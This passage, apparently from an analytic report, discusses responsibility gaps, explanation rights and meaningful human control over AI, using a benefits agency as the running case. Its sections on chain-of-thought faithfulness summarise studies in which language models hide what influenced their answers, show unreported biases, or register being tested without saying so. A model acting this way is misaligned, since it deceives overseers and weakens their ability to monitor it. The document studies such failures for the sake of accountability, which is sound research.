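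An agency can satisfy this demand without satisfying the epistemic condition. The condition applies when the officer approves the recommendation, but the claimant may get her explanation weeks later from a specialist who has had time to study the case. However good that explanation is, it does not show that the officer knew what she was doing. The reverse can also happen if the officer knows exactly why the system made its recommendation but a confidentiality clause prevents her from telling the claimant.

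Robbins disagrees about who should receive the explanation. He thinks the main purpose of explaining an output is to let someone control it by accepting, disregarding, challenging or overruling it, and that this takes expertise. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her a loan because of her debt-to-income ratio cannot judge whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal. Robbins grants that explanations to the people affected can serve other purposes, such as contesting mistakes, and this is the purpose that matters for the claimant. Even if she knows nothing about risk models, she knows that she lost her job in February, which the officer may have no record of.

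### The right to an explanation in EU law

Two European Union laws give people in the claimant's position a right to an explanation. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a February 2025 ruling.

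In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that cost €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating firm. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor.

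The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the process did not excuse the firm from explaining it. If the firm believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

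The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Baum and colleagues considered such counterfactual explanations inferior for Herbert, but the two positions are compatible. The CJEU tied the explanation to her right to express her view and contest the decision, and a counterfactual can show her which data to contest. Herbert needs more information because he has to weigh the system's reasons against his own.

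The GDPR right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so the agency could argue that the right does not apply because an officer approves every recommendation. The CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment weakens that defence somewhat. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A court might reason similarly about an officer who approves nearly everything, but *SCHUFA* was about credit scores and does not settle the matter.

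Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. There are exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions about benefits, so Article 86 appears to have been written for cases like the claimant's. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that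 the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

It is less clear whether she could use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU changed the Act's timetable. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, reports that for systems on the high-risk list, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

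Both rights serve the purpose Coeckelbergh has in mind, but neither requires the officer to have an explanation when she makes the decision. An agency could therefore comply with both and still employ officers who do not know why they are stopping people's payments.

### Whether machine learning is needed at all

Robbins thinks a general requirement for explainable AI is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on the act rather than on who or what performs it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he does not mind if she has no idea why she suddenly starts to dance. She has to explain the hitting because it is harmful, and nobody would conclude from this that children must be able to explain everything they do. Similarly, he argues, loan refusals need explanations whether a person or a machine makes them, and many uses of AI need none.

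One of Robbins's examples is an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and is on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge it by its accuracy alone, since if it misses a cardiac arrest the caller is no worse off than without it. He admits in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm detects one, and then some callers would be worse off. In any case, the example does not help the benefits agency, because a decision to stop someone's income plainly needs an explanation.

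He also has a more radical objection. An explanation helps someone check a decision only if they can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program with rules that can be inspected, and they don't need machine learning. This argument is strong for benefits, because the law sets out who qualifies and a conventional program can compare a person's income with the limit. The agency could still use machine learning to choose which files an officer should examine, much as banks use it to flag suspicious card payments for the customer to confirm.

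The objection is weaker where people can recognise a good reason but could not have listed it beforehand. A manager might never have thought that April's combined strengths predict an early departure, yet see at once why that matters. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new considerations, and says that programmers could then add them to a conventional program. That works for a few considerations, but if thousands of combinations each matter slightly, a program that lists them all would be about as hard to understand as the model it replaced.

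### Relying on a good record

Some philosophers think that evidence of reliability can take the place of explanation. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque AI system if tests and past performance show that it is reliable. They add that a doctor must still deliberate about whether to act on a trustworthy result.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can reasonably rely on an opaque system, but it does less to show that someone is to blame when the system is wrong. The better the evidence of reliability, the more reasonable it was for the officer to approve, and the stronger her excuse for the mistake. Justified trust in a reliable system can therefore still leave a culpability gap.

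A good record is also little help in judging a case where something seems to have gone wrong. Robbins imagines a nurse who asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and is told that it must have been right because the surgeon is the best heart surgeon in the world. The record can also be misleading. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes "shortcuts", where a model achieves high accuracy by using features that have little to do with its task. For instance, it might classify medical images as showing cancer based on non-medical information accidentally left in them. Such a model could do well in tests and fail at a hospital whose images lack that information.

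Ratti argues that scientists keep control over important parts of their work even when they cannot follow how a machine learning model represents its data. His argument concerns research, where a team can often run further tests before it relies on a result. The officer cannot run further tests, so she depends on her agency to have done them.

### Whether humans are any clearer

John Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard, because human decision-makers are often opaque too, even to themselves. An experienced officer may feel that something is wrong with a file and think of her reasons afterwards. Robbins mentions dermatologists, who find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Nobody makes them explain why they sent a patient for a biopsy, and he sees no reason to demand more from an algorithm that outperforms them. Coeckelbergh likewise thinks we should probably not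 ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else.

This is a reason not to demand the complete mechanism, since nobody asks an officer to account for her neurons. The agency must still give reasons, as claimants expect when a person decides unaided. Zerilli and colleagues favour explanations of the kind people give for their actions, in terms of aims and beliefs, which is close to what Baum and colleagues propose. Scale can justify some extra scrutiny of software, because one officer's unconscious bias affects the files on her desk, whereas a bias in the model can affect every claimant.

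### Who needs which understanding

The epistemic condition concerns what a person does, so people who do different things need to understand different things. The officer decides individual cases, so she has to be in a position to know that this claimant may qualify. She therefore needs a warning about the system's known weaknesses, and either the reasons for its recommendation or enough access to the facts to check it herself. She does not need to understand how the system works internally.

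Her managers decide whether to use the system and how quickly officers must work. They need to know how often and for which groups it fails on their own caseload, and what an officer can realistically check in three minutes. Explanations of individual outputs would not give them this information. Robbins notes that the mole algorithm is worse at classifying moles on dark skin, even though skin colour is not a reason for its answers. Managers would discover such a difference only by comparing error rates.

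The developer should know what kinds of errors to expect and tell the agency about them. That may take some understanding of how the system works, especially where tests could miss a shortcut it uses. The claimant does not have to understand anything for someone else to be responsible, but the agency still owes her an explanation because of what it did to her.

The information also has to reach the person who needs it. A warning about seasonal workers does not help the officer if it is in a technical manual that the agency files away. A note that appears beside the claimant's name when she opens the file would put her in a position to know about the problem.

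## How far present AI systems can be understood

The kind of system the agency uses determines whether anyone can write an accurate note beside the claimant's name. Some models are simple enough to read. For the others, people have to rely on explanations that a program computes afterwards, the reasoning that language models write, or research into what happens inside the model.

### Models simple enough to read

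Suppose the benefits system bases each claimant's suspicion score only on whether she missed a letter from the agency and whether she has a new address. The whole model then fits in a small table.

| Missed letter | New address | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

The officer can see why a claimant with both features scores 0.70, and what the score would be if the address were not new. She can also see that the model does not use income, which ought to worry her. Her managers could have noticed this before they bought the model.

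A table like this soon becomes unreadable as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations. A designer can keep the model readable by letting each feature add a fixed number of points, so that 20 numbers and a starting score describe it completely. But such a model cannot give two features together more points than the sum of their separate points, as the one in the table does, unless the designer adds that combination by hand. This may make it less accurate. The agency can measure the difference by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors on old cases. If the readable one does as well, the agency has little excuse for using the other. A points system cannot read a claimant's letters or medical reports, though, and an agency that wants software to do that will probably use a language model.

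### Explanations computed after the fact

A common way to explain an opaque model's score is to divide it among the features using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a joint effort. A program adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. With two features there are only two orders:

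- Missed letter first: it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a rise of 0.20. The new address then raises it to 0.70, a rise of 0.40.
- New address first: it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a rise of 0.10. The missed letter then raises it to 0.70, a rise of 0.50.

The missed letter therefore receives (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and the new address (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.60.

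On its own, the missed letter adds 0.20 to the score, and the new address adds 0.10. The other 0.30, half of the total rise, comes from the combination, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two features. An officer who sees only the resulting values, 0.35 and 0.25, would probably take them for two separate grounds for suspicion. A model without any combination effect, which scored the missed letter alone at 0.45 and the new address alone at 0.35, would produce the same Shapley values. If the officer discovers that the new address is a clerical error and subtracts 0.25, they would expect the score to fall to 0.45, but in the agency's model it falls to 0.30.

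Both numbers describe the score, not the claimant, so neither shows whether the features are evidence of fraud. Someone who has just moved may miss a letter because it went to her old address. The move would then be an innocent explanation for both features, and the combination that the model scores as most suspicious would be rather ordinary.

In real systems, the program needs a rule for representing an absent feature. It often fills in values from other claimants, and different rules give different results. With many features, the program can only estimate the average over all the orders.

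Several interpretability methods, including ones that score features, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title of their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. So the officer should not trust a recommendation more just because its explanation sounds reasonable.

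### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An officer could read it in three minutes, and it looks much like a colleague's notes. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford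 professor favoured it. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

These rates do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% on the new test. The results also depend on how the reasoning is classified. A second method, applied to the same cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The rates also varied with the type of hint. By the main measure, the reasoning mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

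Which text the officer gets to read also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A technician with the full log could discover an influence that someone who sees only the answer would miss.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that they are on different continents.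 GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on about 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. Claude's low rate is compatible with its poor result on hints, since a model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced its answers.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the officer's work. They had seven models decide on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one characteristic. They looked for characteristics that shifted the decisions but that the models cited in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Even dismissing a characteristic as irrelevant counted as citing it.

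They found such characteristics in every model. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and its reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points. These effects are small, and some may have other causes, because a language model wrote the variations and may have changed more than intended. But a shift of 3.7 points would affect about six decisions in 160, and nobody could detect it by reading a single file.

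Written reasoning can therefore be clear and complete without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The two loan decisions might well pass both tests, since each gives a ground on which someone could decide, but neither mentions the sentence about religion. The written steps may also not be the ones that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes mathematics problems where the text contains an error that would have led to a wrong answer, but the model still answers correctly.

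### Whether the explanations help anyway

An imperfect explanation may still help someone predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements and explain them. Most of the cases were short profiles of people, such as patients who might have heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model wrote them.

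However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Would this change your answer?*, which examined unusual behaviour and mistakes, mostly from real conversations with users. They changed one detail of a prompt at a time and measured how often the behaviour recurred. One small model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 for a story and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, the model gave the show's popularity as the reason. But it picked the show in all 30 attempts when the show came first in the list and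 in only 4 out of 30 when it came last. Explanations that two models gave afterwards for their own behaviour did not help other models predict the effect of such changes.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the tasks differed. The officer's routine files look more like the profiles that Mayne and colleagues used. But the wrongly flagged claimant may be one of the unusual cases, and the officer most needs an accurate explanation for her file.

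Newer models may make written reasoning less informative, because they can do more without it. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could degrade as the technology develops.

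### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that this had proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

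Researchers have had more success translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, though the descriptions became more informative as training continued. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

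Tools that read a model's activations are not yet much help with the kind of question the officer has. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the translation method, tested it and two other such tools. A strong language model predicted whether a particular change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but they mentioned the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. An officer could learn from such a tool that the model had represented the claimant's new address, and still not know whether the address made any difference.

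Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons, the small units that make up a network, are predictable and have functions that people can describe concisely. Co-author Nick Cammarata goes further in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, developers have a much better starting point than they thought, but they would still have to work out how a great many neurons combined to produce one claimant's score.

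### Who has access

These internal methods require access to a model's activations, which only the developer has unless the model is open-weight, in which case anyone with the skill and equipment to run it can use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators and code for open-weight models. An agency that rents a closed model over the internet usually gets only text, and the officer sees only the part of that text the agency shows her. If the agency publishes a readable points system, anyone can read it, including the claimant.

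An agency can still experiment on a closed model by running the claimant's file again without the new address and checking whether the recommendation changes. One repetition may not be enough, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, a language model can give different answers to the same input. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them about $1 to $2. If benefits files cost no more, the agency could investigate all 160 of the officer's cases for $160 to $320 a day and have the results before she opened the first one. She would learn that the recommendation depended on the new address, and could spend her three minutes asking the claimant whether she had moved.

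## What makes human control meaningful

An officer who learns that a recommendation depended on a new address must also be able to act on that knowledge. Her override gives her some power, but campaigners against autonomous weapons concluded more than a decade ago that being able to intervene is not enough. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons. The group held that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and should therefore remain morally responsible for them.

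A common alternative was to ask for a "human in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why this is too weak. A person in the loop may affect only the steps that matter least morally. She may have so little information, or so few options, that her job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. Even if she acts deliberately and makes a real difference to the outcome, she may misjudge what the machine can do. Naming her as the responsible person does not solve the problem. Criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention, so a prosecution might fail, and a conviction would be unfair.

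The benefits officer is in the loop in this sense. Her override affects the last step, but she has no say in which records the system uses, how many mistakes the agency tolerates or how long she gets for each file.

### The weapons talks

By 2014 meaningful human control had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, and they produced no rules for most of the time since 2014.

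In June 2026 the chair of the treaty's expert group circulated a draft that included a version of both conditions. It would have required states to be able to adequately predict, trace and explain a weapon's behaviour, and lawful use would have required "human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued that the explainability requirement helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

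Much of this disappeared before the group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Russia, India and Israel objected that the meaning of "explainability" and "traceability" was unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing explainability as an understanding of a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The final report contains none of these terms. It also omits the draft's ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and its cap on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.

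Pakistan explained in 2025 that human judgement means deciding, for instance, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Human control is the power to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. Some delegations later wanted to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who objected, because the new wording could allow control without human involvement. In a UN transcript from September, Turkey states for the record that the text's mentions of "control and human judgment" do not require constant direct human control.

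The expert group did agree in its report to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out a difficulty with this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one component may spot the target today and a different one tomorrow. It may then be impossible to determine in advance what the "system" consists of, and so what a human has to control.

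On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed in Geneva to start developing an international instrument over the next two years. The conference chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). No treaty defines "meaningful human control" after 13 years of debate about the phrase, and the most detailed definitions come from philosophers.

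### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the debate about free will. Some philosophers think that people are responsible only if they have a special power to escape the ordinary causes of behaviour. Machines have no such power, so on this view every decision that people delegate to a machine might reduce the amount of responsibility in the world. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew instead on compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like any other event. For modern compatibilists, responsibility depends on whether the person controls her actions rationally.

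They chose the theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. She has this control if the mechanism that led to the action, meaning the way she came to do it, meets two conditions.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, someone acting on it would recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on that reason. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone in the street who needs help and recognise that as a reason to go out, but be unable to act on it. She is therefore not to blame for staying indoors. Moderate responsiveness allows for ordinary failings, so an officer who ignores one good reason can still be responsible, as long as her way of deciding would respond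 to such reasons often enough.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which rules out brainwashing and manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza think that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions have effects and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she bases these beliefs on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this way and cannot blame the coin for the result. Much the same is true of an officer who decides at the start of the week to approve everything until the week ends.

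Guidance control depends on the mechanism that actually operated, not on whether the person could have brought about a different outcome. Jones, the poisoner in the Frankfurt case, had guidance control because he acted for his own reasons and Black never interfered.

### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is mainly about what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to people and machines together. Drawing on philosophers who think tools can form part of a person's thinking, they treat the software and its users as a single mechanism. They replace responsiveness to reasons with a condition called tracking, and ownership with one called tracing.

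Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, comes back to see Roger Federer win match point against Rafael Nadal, and concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does win this year, but rain had interrupted the match and the channel was showing the previous year's final between the same players. The viewer has good grounds for her true belief, but Nozick would deny that she knows it, because she would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

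Applied to a system that decides whether to do something, tracking is a pair of conditionals:

- If the relevant reasons supported the action, the system would carry it out.
- If they did not support it, the system would not carry it out.

These conditionals are about what *would* happen, so a perfect record does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Suppose that in a set of 100 test photographs every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass. A classifier that detects only snow gets all 100 right, but if someone swaps the backgrounds, it gets all 100 wrong. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to answer "wolf" when shown a wolf, and not when shown a husky, across a wide variety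 of settings.

No real system passes such a test every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can track reasons, and say people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They add that the condition covers the operator's reasons as well as the facts. If a commander would call off an attack if she learned that children were at the target, the system must be able to detect the children and must also stop when she changes her mind.

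Suppose the claimant was in hospital when the agency's letter came, and afterwards moved in with her sister. Suppose also that the rules excuse anyone who misses a letter because they were in hospital. The small model that uses only the missed letter and the new address gives her a suspicion score of 0.70 whether or not she was in hospital, so on its own the software does not track the reason that matters most in her case.

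But the officer is also part of the system. If she would have noticed a discharge note in the file, or phoned the claimant and heard about the operation, the payments would have continued, so the system as a whole tracks the reason. If she would have approved the recommendation anyway, her presence makes no difference to tracking. This explains more exactly what is wrong with a merely nominal human in the loop, since the same people would lose their money without her.

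The agency cannot test for this just by rerunning the software with one detail changed, because the software has no field for hospital stays. It would have to give officers realistic test files, some with a discharge note, and see how often the payments stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, so an agency that has never run such a test has not met their condition, even if its officers are careful.

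If the system fails, the agency may be able to change how it is used instead of improving the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. A city could keep the car under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane, where it never meets them. The agency could likewise send everyone who missed a letter to a team that has time to phone them, and keep the software for simpler cases.

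### Tracing

Like Aristotle's drunken offenders, a drunk driver who causes a crash is responsible even if she could no longer drive properly, because we can trace the crash back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, we would trace the crash to that person instead. Philosophers call this tracing, and most theories of responsibility rely on it.

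Where many people and machines contribute to an outcome, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the trail lead to at least one human who helped to design, program, operate or deploy the system. That person must meet two requirements at once:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and the role she occupies.

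The benefits officer probably meets the second requirement, since her name is on the decision. She does not meet the first if nobody has told her that the system has no information about hospital stays and she has no way to find out. A manager who could have asked the vendor about this before buying the system, and who knows that she answers for the purchase, meets both. The system can therefore satisfy the tracing condition through the manager even if the officer does not understand the system.

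Van den Hoven had earlier used the example of airline pilots to discuss how much someone in the officer's position must check for herself. Airliners have systems that steer them away from each other in an emergency, and pilots normally defer to these systems but may override them. He argues that a pilot should find out in advance, herself or through someone else, whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked but did not, and then cannot prevent a collision, her responsibility traces back to that omission. But she also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if one of them failed her, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, the officer should ask at the start what the software leaves out, and the vendor should have an answer ready.

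To satisfy the tracing condition, an organisation must do more than appoint someone to take the blame. In 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a human test driver was on board. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that designating that driver, or a software engineer, as responsible is not enough for tracing. The person also needs suitable training, and the technology must make it feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

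The drunk driver example has limits when applied to AI. She knew when she drank that her driving might cause a serious accident that same evening. A manager who bought the benefits system two years ago may have known only that some claimants would wrongly lose money. Matthias's argument left open whether such general foresight is enough for blame, and tracing only moves that question to an earlier moment.

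### Control without a decision on every case

If meaningful control means tracking and tracing, a human does not have to approve every action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. M. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide whether and where to deploy a weapon. They would then use it only where it will behave as they intend, and would be to blame if they used it elsewhere.

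Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the controller can be far away in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A rule that tells her to consider all this does not make her able to do so. She also has to feel that what the drone does is her own doing, and there is some reason to think that reliance on computers weakens that feeling.

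For the benefits agency, this means that officers' approvals are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for meaningful control. A system that stopped payments automatically could in principle be under meaningful control if it responded to hospital stays and everything else that matters, and if someone at the agency understood the system and knew she was responsible for it. It is difficult to make a system respond to everything that matters, which is one reason to have a person look at the file.

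### Two commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use two military cases to show what follows from their conditions. In one, a commander has an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. She knows this and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage, and succeeds. They conclude that she had meaningful control over the weapon. It responded to her reasons, even though they were bad, and to the features of the battlefield that she wanted it to respond to. She understood what it could do, and she is clearly to blame.

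In the other case nobody intends any harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training and overrate the weapon. The necessary understanding is divided between the two groups, and no single person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

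The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. The vendor's engineers know that the software has no hospital data, but they assume that officers check for such things. The officer, who knows that she is answerable for each decision, assumes that the software has checked. A sentence on her screen about the missing hospital data could correct her assumption.

The verdict that there is a gap is open to doubt, though. Anyone who is *in a position* to understand meets the tracing condition, so commanders who could have asked the programmers about the weapon's limits might qualify. There is a gap only if they had no reasonable way to find out. The programmers' reason for feeling no responsibility also matters. If they had good grounds to believe that the commanders knew the limits, they were mistaken about a fact, which can excuse them. If they knew that the commanders overrated the weapon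 but considered that none of their business, their mistake was moral, and Aristotle would not have accepted it as an excuse.

### How the two conditions overlap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account makes understandable algorithms part of meaningful human control, although people who call for both usually present them as separate demands. The first part of tracing requires that someone can understand what the system does. If nobody can, the system is not under meaningful human control, even if people have buttons to operate it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), similarly called users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control".

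The overlap is only partial. Tracing requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and likely effects, which the agency needs when it decides whether to buy the software. It does not require anyone to know why the software picked out a particular claimant, so a system can satisfy the condition and still leave the officer unable to explain the choice to her on the telephone. Kozlovski notes that it is also unclear whether a person must understand the system's inner logic as an expert would or only know how the system usually behaves. He thinks the framework is vague about this on purpose, so that people can adapt it to different uses.

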